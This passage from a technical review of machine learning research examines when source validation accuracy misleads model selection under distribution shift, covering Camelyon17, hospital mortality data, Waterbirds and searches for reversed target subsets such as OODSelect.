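For example, with τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the theorem guarantees that at least 22% of positive decisions flip if the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, and at least 99% if it uses 100. Each feature lowers the score by 0.05 on average, so the total average drop grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

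In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data always raised source accuracy. When the labels were noisy, more data also led the classifier to use more nuisance features with larger weights, and target accuracy fell. Without noise, target accuracy rose too. Source accuracy could therefore mislead a developer who has noisy labels and compares models trained on different amounts of data. Miller and colleagues found no such problem when they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with its ordinary labels.

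The sign of the relation also depends on the direction of the shift. In the simulations, the relation was negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of directly opposing the classifier's weights, and became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' Gaussian analysis, in which a shift in a random direction barely changes the ranking.

### Which datasets have a correlation shift

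The OoD-Bench estimates of diversity and correlation shift indicate which common datasets resemble Colored MNIST. They come from Ye and colleagues, a different group from Ye, Xie and colleagues:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
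| NICO (animals and vehicles in different settings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the cue) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The Camelyon17 figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.80 and a value above the theoretical maximum of 1. The method works better on Colored MNIST, where the true value is known. Ye and colleagues fixed the colour-label agreement at 10% in training and set it to 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the test data. The correlation shift in these cases is by definition 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are somewhat low but in the right order.

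As ImageNetV2 shows, a large correlation shift need not reverse the ranking. In Colored MNIST, lowering the label noise from 25% to 5% leaves the relation between colour and label unchanged, so the correlation shift is identical, but rho goes from −1 to +1. This is because the ranking depends on how much the cue adds to source accuracy as well as on how much the cue changes, and correlation shift measures only the change.

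In Ye and colleagues' version of NICO, a dataset of real photographs, the setting is a strong cue to the class. Most source animals are in forests or on grass, and most source vehicles are on snow or beaches. A rule based only on the setting would score 96.3% on the source and 10% on the target. Networks trained with ERM scored 72.1% on the target, so they clearly used more than the setting. Ye and colleagues chose these networks using a separate validation set in which the settings and classes were balanced. They avoided source validation on Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO, and warned that very high source accuracy often goes with low target accuracy under a correlation shift.

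Measuring a correlation shift this way requires labelled target data, which a developer relying on source validation does not have. Unlabelled images are not enough, because the same colours appear in the training and test data and only their pairing with the labels differs. The earth mover's distance, a standard measure of the distance between image distributions, was 0.06 when the colour-label relation was the same in both sets and only 0.08 when it was almost completely reversed.

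### Adding misleading cues to hospital records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea on medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. Their models predicted whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital, using measurements from the first 48 hours. The data covered 30,680 patients, 11.5% of whom died. The training hospitals were in the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States, and the target hospitals were in the South.

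Zhang and colleagues added an artificial yes-or-no feature to each record that matched the outcome at a chosen rate. In the strongest version, it matched for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions but only 10% in the South. They also kept a separate group of hospitals with no recorded region, where the feature matched for 50% of patients.

They then compared source validation with selection on this separate group. They selected from ten random hyperparameter settings each time and repeated the search five times. The scores below are ERM's AUROC on the target. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so 0.5 is chance level.

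| Change to the data | Source validation | Selection on separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Added feature, 50% average match in training | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Added feature, 70% average match | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Added feature, 90% average match | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Strong misleading noise in admission weight | 0.209 | 0.492 |
| Biased sampling by gender, gender hidden | 0.766 | 0.778 |
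| Biased sampling by gender, gender included | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the strongest added feature, source validation chose models that ranked patients worse than chance, although much better ones were available. The seven domain generalization methods in the study showed the same pattern, scoring between 0.317 and 0.400 with source validation and between 0.612 and 0.733 with selection on the separate hospitals.

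With a 70% match, both rules did equally badly. The cue lowered AUROC by almost 0.2 compared with the unchanged data, but neither rule found a candidate that did not rely on it. A harmful cue can therefore produce little measurable regret if all the candidates rely on it to a similar extent.

In the row with misleading noise, Zhang and colleagues shifted recorded weights in one direction for patients who died and in the other for those who survived, and reversed the directions in the target. The separate hospitals had no such shift. Selecting models on data from those hospitals more than doubled the average score, but the score stayed near chance and varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 0.18).

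The cue in the last two rows was created by leaving out some patients. In the Midwestern sample, for instance, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, while in the target sample 10% of the men and 50% of the women did. Selecting models on the separate hospitals, where the death rate was 30% for both men and women, helped only slightly. Adding gender as an input made the models worse under both rules, because they could then use the cue directly.

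Validation on the separate hospitals did better in these results partly because Zhang and colleagues made the cue there intermediate between the training regions and the target. Without an added cue, source validation did as well or slightly better. In a similar comparison on chest X-rays from four collections, the ERM model chosen by source validation had an average AUROC of 0.862 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.845 for the model chosen using a separate collection.

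## Camelyon17: a disputed reversal on hospital data

Zhang and colleagues found that source validation chose models that did worse than chance on hospital records, but only after they had added a strong misleading feature to the data. Camelyon17, a set of hospital images, has a naturally occurring shift. Researchers agree that source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy on Camelyon17, but disagree about whether the two are unrelated or partly inversely related.

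The Camelyon17 images show lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Most studies use the version in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. This version contains about 450,000 small square patches cut from 50 large microscope slides, ten from each hospital. A model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

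| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Source validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation hospital | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Target | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the patches differ in colour. Koh and colleagues chose the hospital with the most distinctive-looking patches as the target. When they moved one of its ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the accuracy loss therefore comes from the change of hospital rather than from the target slides being harder to classify.

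### Equal source accuracy, unequal target accuracy

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, ten times with the same hyperparameters and different random seeds. Source accuracy averaged 93.2%, while target accuracy averaged 70.3% and had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between seeds. If the target accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten such networks is about 10 points above the average, so a developer who picks one at random has an expected regret of about 10 points.

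They concluded that some models do well on both source and target data, but that nobody can reliably find them using only the training and validation data. Selecting models on data from the validation hospital gave better results than selecting them on source validation data, but networks with similar accuracy at the validation hospital often differed widely at the target hospital.

They also trained models with three methods designed for shifted data. One of these, CORAL, aligns feature statistics across training domains. Of the four methods, counting ERM, it had the highest average source accuracy (95.4%) and the lowest average target accuracy (59.5%). The differences in source accuracy were small compared with the variation between seeds, so this is only weak evidence of a reversal.

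Miller and colleagues found the same spread across many architectures. Among their models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. They then changed how they trained the models, to see what would tighten the relation:

| Models | R², single runs | R², averages over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early using the validation hospital | Not given | 0.46 |
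| Stopped early using source validation | Not given | 0.77 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained with random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds barely changed the first figure, so random variation between runs cannot be the whole explanation. The colour changes, which imitate differences in staining, raised average target accuracy as well as R². This is good evidence that staining causes much of the scatter. However, all the models trained this way had fairly high source accuracy, so the relation might not hold for weaker ones. Miller and colleagues do not explain why stopping early by source validation helped so much.

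The small number of slides may also contribute. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so 85,054 patches from ten slides contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated patches would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with photographs of aeroplanes and cats by building test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. The fit was much worse with one or two originals per class than with hundreds (an R² of 0.66 against 0.94). Repeating the training photographs in the same way weakened the fit less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class.

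The source validation set has a related weakness. The patches are 96 pixels wide and start every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share two thirds of their area. Validation patches come from the same slides as training patches, and some very probably overlap with them. The early version of iWildCam also had near-copies of training photographs in its source test set, and its correlation was much weaker. Source accuracy on Camelyon17 may partly measure how well a model remembers 30 particular slides. Holding out whole slides for validation would test this.

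### Retraining only the last layer

Teney and colleagues looked for a reversal within this scatter. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds, froze everything except the final linear layer, and retrained that layer from random weights. They used ten seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ERM models.

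The number of passes mattered, but the retraining seed made little difference. Within nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The effect is small, since in enlarged plots that use the validation hospital instead of the target, classifiers built on the same network differ by only about two or three points in source accuracy and by a similar amount in accuracy at the validation hospital.

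To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers to rely on different features. They trained 24 linear classifiers at once on the same frozen features, minimizing

classification loss + λ · Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h).

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network computes for image x, and g_i(h) is classifier i's highest class score. The gradient ∇g_i(h) measures how strongly that score responds to each feature. The second term, the *diversity loss*, is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way.

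For a linear classifier, the gradient is its list of weights for the predicted class. With two features, a pair of classifiers that both have weights (1, 0) adds 1 to the diversity loss for each image. A pair with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds 0, and a pair with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) adds −1. But if the first feature is informative, the classification loss discourages the last pair, because a classifier that uses that feature backwards gets most images wrong.

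Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because, with 24 classifiers, this gave a wide range of source accuracies. When that many classifiers are pushed apart this strongly, some have to rely on features that predict the label less well. Repeating the procedure for every network, seed and number of passes gave 24,000 models.

On several of the ten networks, the target accuracy of these models first rises with source accuracy and then falls. The ERM models are at the end of this decline, where source accuracy is highest. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point after which a model overfits to the source hospitals. The pattern is hard to see on some of the other networks, partly because even this method leaves large parts of the plot empty.

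In a pool like this, selecting by source validation accuracy correctly rules out the weak models on the rising side, but among the models on the falling side it favors those with the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy. Rho over the whole pool can still be positive, as in the six-model example at the start.

### How a fall becomes a vertical line

Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues reproduced that line from their own data. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all ten pretrained networks together, the falling pattern disappeared.

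An invented example with three networks shows why. Each cell gives source accuracy, then target accuracy, in per cent:

| Network | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 78 | 97, 77 | 98, 76 |
| B | 96, 68 | 97, 67 | 98, 66 |
| C | 96, 60 | 97, 59 | 98, 58 |

Within each network, rho is −1. After ten passes, all three networks have a source accuracy of 98%, so plotting only those models gives a vertical line, which cannot show the reversal. When all nine models are plotted together, the differences between networks obscure the reversal, and the Pearson correlation is only −0.11.

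In the example, source validation leaves the three ten-pass models tied, and picking one at random gives an average regret of 11.3 points. Only 2 of those points come from the falling pattern, and the other 9.3 come from not knowing which network is best.

The proportions on the real data look similar. Among ordinary ERM models, the fall within a network is a few points at most, while target accuracy has a standard deviation of more than 6 points across training seeds. A developer choosing among such models on Camelyon17 therefore probably loses far more target accuracy to underspecification than to the reversal.

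### Misspecification

Teney and colleagues call the cause of a reversal *misspecification*, which means that the models with the best source accuracy are not those with the best target accuracy. Getting the best target accuracy therefore requires accepting lower source accuracy. Underspecification instead leaves models tied on source accuracy, and extra information could break those ties.

They prove that this can happen in linear regression. A small case contains the main idea. Suppose the outcome y equals a stable feature x plus noise with variance 1. A second feature s equals y plus independent noise with standard deviation α, and α is 1 in the source. Predicting y from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 on both source and target. The best source predictor that uses both features is their average, (x + s)/2, and its mean squared error is

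¼ + ¼α².

On the source this is 0.5, so adding s halves the error. If α is 1.5 on the target, the error there is 0.81, so s still helps. If α is 2, the error is 1.25 and the model would do better without s. The ranking reverses once α exceeds √3 (about 1.73).

On average, s only becomes noisier and never points the wrong way, unlike colour in Colored MNIST. A tissue detail that a new hospital's scanner records less clearly could behave like this, so a reversal on medical images does not require a cue that changes its meaning.

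Teney and colleagues also suggest that the patterns follow the size of the shift, with mild shifts giving a rising line, larger ones a vertical line or no trend, still larger ones a falling line, and extreme ones a low horizontal line. They describe this ordering as informal. Size alone cannot determine the pattern, since changing only the label noise reversed the ranking on Colored MNIST.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply the word "misspecified" to datasets, whereas Teney and colleagues apply it to training objectives. They argue that many popular benchmarks are misspecified because they are meant to test harmful spurious correlations but do not contain shifts that make those correlations harmful. Target accuracy generally rises with source accuracy on such a benchmark, whereas misspecification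 in Teney and colleagues' sense makes target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets without the diversity loss. They trained standard models with ERM and other well-known methods, generally with ten seeds, and recorded source and target accuracy after every pass. They count reversals on four of the five, but their strength varies a great deal:

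| Dataset | Task | Relation between source and target |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign research abstracts to categories | Clear fall |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Clear fall |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Peaks at different passes when fine-tuning the whole model; almost no conflict when training only the last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small fall among the best models |
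| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict return to hospital | Mostly rising |

Only WildTime-arXiv and Waterbirds show a reversal over much of the plotted range. The Yearbook result still matters for model selection because developers choose among the best models, but the differences there are small.

WildTime-arXiv contains abstracts from an online archive of research papers, in 172 categories. The source and target abstracts come from different periods. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small language model, with five approaches:

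- ERM;
- sampling every category equally often;
- mixup;
- selective mixup, which restricts which examples it blends;
- adjusting a trained model's predictions for a change in how common each category is.

Source accuracies ranged from roughly 44% to 54% and target accuracies from roughly 39% to 49%. Target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose, across the passes of a single run and across methods. In an earlier version of the paper, Teney and colleagues concluded that source validation is a poor way to decide when to stop training or to choose between models.

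Changing category frequencies may explain part of the reversal. A model that favours the categories most common in the source period gains accuracy there, but loses it later if those categories become rarer. Equal sampling and adjusted predictions both reduce that advantage. The experiment does not measure how much this effect contributes, so it is unclear whether the models also learned different features.

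Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset with misleading backgrounds. In the training images, each of the two kinds of bird usually appears against a different background, and Teney and colleagues say this pairing is reversed in the test images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and also trained linear classifiers on frozen features from such a network. In both cases, target scores fell as source accuracy rose. The target scores ranged from a little over 50% to almost 90%, a much larger difference than the falls among ERM models on Camelyon17.

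However, the target score on Waterbirds is not ordinary accuracy. It is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. This can reverse a ranking without any shift at all. Suppose 90% of the source images have the usual background:

| Model | Usual background | Unusual background | Source accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98 | 60 | 94.2 | 60 |
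| Q | 93 | 85 | 92.2 | 85 |

P has the higher source accuracy, but Q is far better on the worst group, even on test images from the source. Q has higher overall accuracy than P only when the share of usual backgrounds falls below 83%. When half the backgrounds are unusual, P scores 79% and Q scores 89%.

Scoring models on their worst group therefore makes a reversal easier to find, but it probably did not create this one. If the association between bird and background is reversed in the test images, models that rely on the background should lose overall accuracy too. Worst-group scoring also does not always produce a reversal. Models tested on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS are scored on their worst region, and they still lie close to a rising line when that score is plotted against in-distribution accuracy.

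Teney and colleagues also found reversals in published results that the original papers did not emphasize. On three benchmarks for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the data-modification methods that did better on the source data did worse on the target data. The same researchers had found a positive relation on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

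### Did earlier studies leave out the relevant models?

Wenzel and colleagues had examined 172 pairs of datasets and found none where out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues reply that such studies include too few models with lower in-distribution accuracy. Adding architectures may not fix this, because different architectures trained in the same way often learn similar features. Fixing the length of training removes the variation that revealed the fall on Camelyon17, and combining several pretrained networks in one plot hides any variation that remains.

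The argument is a convincing criticism of what a vertical line can prove, especially since Wenzel and colleagues had narrowed their range of settings beforehand, but it is less convincing as an explanation of their results. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layers of networks that had already learned from Camelyon17, while Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, so reproducing a vertical line from the first pool does not prove that the vertical lines in the second conceal a fall. Settling this would require plotting the networks of Wenzel and colleagues after every training pass, separately for each pretrained network. Most of the vertical lines Wenzel and colleagues found also come from SVIRO, a car-seat dataset that Teney and colleagues did not test.

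On Camelyon17, the clearest falls in target accuracy as source accuracy rises appear among models that few developers would train. Teney and colleagues trained these models with a diversity loss, which pushes classifiers away from the most predictive features, and tuned it to produce a wide range of source accuracies. The results show that the frozen networks contain features that give lower source accuracy and higher target accuracy, but not that an ordinary hyperparameter search would find them.

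Among the ERM models, most of the effect comes from the length of training. Developers do choose how long to train, but the result does not carry over to every dataset. Teney and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues as evidence of a similar conflict during fine-tuning. In those experiments, however, effective robustness fell while target accuracy kept rising.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur, and recommend tracking several measures instead of source accuracy alone. They also note that the best published methods on Camelyon17 exceed the highest source and target accuracies in their experiments, because those methods use additional knowledge of the task. The conflict between source and target accuracy is therefore specific to the pool of models they tested. The colour changes that Miller and colleagues tried also use knowledge of the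 task, and they improved target accuracy and made source accuracy a better predictor of it.

### A replication with ordinary training

In *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, Makino, Park and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary candidates, training ERM models with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. They again found a negative relation between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17. This partly answers the objection to the diverse models, although they show the relation only in a plot, without a correlation coefficient. The same kind of comparison gave a positive relation on PACS and VLCS, and they describe reversals as the exception.

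They also tested a training method with a penalty that discourages the network from grouping images by hospital. A hyperparameter, which they call α (unrelated to the α above), sets the strength of the penalty. As α increased from 0 to 192 on Camelyon17, source accuracy fell and target accuracy rose. Source validation selected α = 0, which switches the penalty off:

| Choice of α | How they chose it | Target accuracy (%) |
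|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source validation | 61.9 |
| 192 | After examining target results | 72.7 |

These figures are averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, so the gap of almost 11 points is too large to be seed noise. This gap is much larger than the fall among the ERM models of Teney and colleagues because the pool now contains a setting that directly trades source accuracy for less dependence on the hospital.

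The gap overstates the method's improvement over standard training. Makino and colleagues list a target accuracy of 65.8% for ERM with hyperparameters chosen by source validation, although differences in training make the comparison inexact. They also had to look at the target results to find α = 192. They suggest choosing α without target data by leaving out one training hospital at a time, but did not test this. On PACS and VLCS, where source and target accuracy rose together, increasing the penalty did not improve target accuracy, so a developer who applied it without knowing the kind of shift could lose source accuracy without improving target accuracy.

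## Test sets whose average hides reversed subsets

On Camelyon17, plotting several pretrained networks together hid a downward trend that was visible within most of them. Averaging over target examples can similarly hide a reversal, because models can improve on most examples while getting steadily worse on the rest.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 target images are ordinary, and that accuracy on them rises by one point for each point of source accuracy. On the other 200, it falls by two points. The accuracies, in per cent, are then:

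| Model | Source | 800 ordinary images | 200 other images | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 40 | 68 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 85 | 20 | 72 |

Over all the images, rho is +1 and selecting by source validation accuracy gives E, with zero regret. On the 200 other images, rho is −1 and E scores 40 points lower than A. The overall average still rises by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points for each point of source accuracy. With these slopes, the overall ranking reverses only if the other images make up more than a third of the target.

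### Reversals on single images and in small groups

In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues looked for this pattern one image at a time. They define an image's *accuracy profile* as the probability that a model with overall accuracy p classifies that image correctly, for each value of p. Target accuracy is the average of all the target images' profiles, so it can rise with p even if many individual profiles fall.

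They used these profiles to assemble CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 CINIC-10 images on which standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 get worse as their CIFAR-10 accuracy improves. A 20-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes with a loss of nearly 20 points on CIFAR-10-Neg. Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect positive linear relationship between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole.

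Kaplun and colleagues attribute some but not all falling profiles to wrong or ambiguous labels. For example, one ImageNet photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, and only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which makes them less likely to answer "Dalmatian". The paper describes CIFAR-10-Neg as having little label noise. Pretrained networks had far fewer images with falling profiles than networks trained from scratch, even at the same overall accuracy.

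In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied groups of images instead. In one of their datasets, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority group. The majority group makes up 90% of the source data and half of the target data. They trained 500 ERM models on each of six datasets and plotted accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group.

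The points formed a curve, which bent more on the three datasets with a spurious feature than on the three where the minority was merely rare. Strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data bent the curve further. The shape was the same across architectures, hyperparameters and training lengths, with or without pretraining. A curve that always rises leaves the ranking unchanged, but Liang and colleagues also found ranges in which models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

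The effect on model selection depends on how steep that deterioration is. If minority accuracy changes by t points for each point gained on the majority, then

change in source accuracy = 0.9 + 0.1t

change in target accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5t.

When t is between −1 and 0, minority accuracy falls but both averages rise. For example, if majority accuracy goes from 90% to 94% and minority accuracy from 60% to 58%, source accuracy rises from 87% to 90.4% and target accuracy from 75% to 76%. When t is between −9 and −1, source accuracy rises while target accuracy falls, so selecting by source validation accuracy gives a model with lower average target accuracy as well as lower minority accuracy.

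### Searching for a reversed subset

Liang and colleagues knew the groups in advance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for reversed subsets without any information about groups. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source examples.
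2. Record whether each model classifies each target example correctly.
3. Choose S, the number of target examples to select.
4. Give each target example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

   correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples using models that played no part in the search.

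The correlation is Pearson's, computed on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The models and their source accuracies stay the same, and only the choice of target examples changes.

The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with different hyperparameters and with or without pretraining. The text models ranged from BERT to GPT-2. For each target set, the table below gives the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues list with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower:

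| Target set | Models | Examples | Selected | Pearson, all | Pearson, selected | Rho, all | Rho, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
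| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets can have much stronger reversals. On 30,000 of the chest X-rays, or 42% of them, both correlations were −0.99.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that using rank correlation instead of Pearson's correlation does not change their findings. This holds for most of the target sets, but the selected subsets on PACS and hospital 5 have a positive rho. A few outlying models can make Pearson's correlation negative even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rank most models similarly. Applying the −0.3 threshold to rho would shrink the largest subset from 60,000 patches to 15,000 at hospital 5, and from 250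 sketches to 20 on PACS. The largest subsets of the other five target sets would stay about the same size or grow slightly.

The two Camelyon17 sets are much larger than the usual validation and target sets, so they apparently come from different hospitals. This may partly explain why the correlation over all patches is so much higher here than in earlier studies of that dataset.

### What the size of a subset means

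A subset can have a negative correlation even when many of its images are ordinary, so the 77% figure for chest X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of the individual X-rays. In the five-model example, only 200 images are reversed. Adding 300 ordinary images to them gives a subset of 500 on which accuracy is 63% for A, 62% for B, 61% for C, 60% for D and 59% for E. This subset is half of the target set and has a correlation of −1, although only a fifth of the target set is reversed. A search for a large subset with a negative correlation will tend to add ordinary images in this way.

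The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing the wrong model. E scores 40 points lower than A on the 200 reversed images but only 4 points lower on the 500, and rho is −1 in both cases. Since accuracy over all the chest X-rays rises with source accuracy, accuracy on the excluded 23% must rise more than three times as steeply as it falls on the selected 77%. The fall on the selected X-rays may therefore be shallow. Selection regret within each subset would be more useful to a developer than the correlation.

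### Could the search have found the reversals by chance?

A search over so many possible subsets will find a negative correlation even in pure noise. If 1,000 models guess at random on 1,000 images, correctness on about half of the images will, by chance, have a slightly negative correlation with source accuracy. The models' average accuracy on those images will have a correlation of about −0.5 with source accuracy, because the small chance correlations add up while the rest of the noise averages out. With 1,000 new models, the correlation on the same images would be about zero.

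Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by using 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% to measure the final correlations. The large reversals on X-rays and comments persist in that last group, so they are not specific to the models used in the search.

Random splitting can still put closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides of the split. A further test on chest X-rays used different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, for the search and the final measurement. The correlation changed in strength but stayed reversed. This dataset had the strongest reversals, so the result may not hold for datasets with weaker ones.

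Randomly chosen subsets kept a positive correlation, usually close to that of the whole target set once they contained a few hundred examples. Small size alone therefore does not reverse the correlation. However, this comparison doesn't test the effect of searching for subsets, since these were chosen at random.

The other baseline, the examples that models misclassify most often, is meant to rule out general difficulty and label noise as explanations. Its correlation is exactly zero for many of the smaller subsets, presumably because nearly every model gets all of those examples wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. This provides little evidence about label noise of the kind in the Dalmatian photograph, where weak models predict the given label and strong ones do not. Hard examples can also have a negative correlation, as at hospital 5, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches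 had a rho of −0.74 and the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had a rho of +0.26.

Differences in labelling are a plausible alternative explanation for the chest X-ray results, because the hospital collections followed different annotation guidelines. A model that learns the source guidelines more precisely will do worse on target images where the two sets of guidelines disagree, even if it uses no spurious feature. Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy labels can make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, although the noise in their experiments was in the training data.

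Results from zero-shot vision-language models provide some evidence that simple label errors do not explain the reversals. These models' accuracies on the selected subsets correlated strongly and positively with their accuracies on the source data. The weakest correlation was 0.62, on VLCS, and none was below 0.94 on the chest X-rays. If the subsets consisted mainly of mislabelled images, the better zero-shot models should also have done worse on them. This does not rule out different annotation guidelines, which a zero-shot model never learned. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence of robustness, since these models may have been trained on both sets or on neither.

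Weak models could also produce a reversal that is irrelevant to model selection. VLCS has five classes, so a broken network that guesses uniformly at random scores about 20% on any subset. A good network that consistently mistakes the selected photographs for another class scores lower on them, but no developer would prefer the broken network. Some models scored near or below chance on the selected Terra Incognita images, while all models stayed above chance on Camelyon17. Recomputing the correlations for only the models with the highest source accuracy would show whether the reversals affect realistic choices.

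The results on held-out models are good evidence that the reversal is not due to chance in the choice of models. But the search and the final measurement use the same target images, so the results cannot show that the reversal extends to new images. Testing that would require a description of the subset, such as "night photographs of partly hidden animals", and a second sample of images that fit it.

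### What the subsets contain

On Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs resemble the training data, with bobcats near the centre of the picture in daylight. The selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. This is consistent with the models relying on daylight or on the animal's position, although a few examples are weak evidence about a set of 1,500 photographs.

The chest X-rays come with clinical and demographic records, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could compare the subset with the whole target set. The share with no abnormal finding was almost the same (39% in the subset and 38% overall), but 68% of the subset had a label for other pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race and in the share with support devices such as tubes.

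MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the finding as models improving diagnosis overall but doing worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. The difference between 68% and 61% supports this only indirectly. Better models could still do better on these patients even if a subset contains more of them, because other images in the subset may cause the reversal. A direct test would measure the correlation over all patients with pleural conditions.

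For datasets without such records, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language and vision-language models to describe how the selected images differed from the source images. The descriptions for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although the dataset contains ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers acknowledge that the method gave inconsistent results.

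Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random ones would. This shows that the search is stable, but not that the selected images share a meaningful property, because every search used the same target images. Selecting the images furthest from the source in CLIP's feature space did not produce the reversals, which suggests that looking unusual is not enough to cause them.

The evidence that reversed subsets exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that spurious features cause them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract that a positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which fits the evidence better than the "is often" in another version.

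### Are benchmarks with a rising line misspecified?

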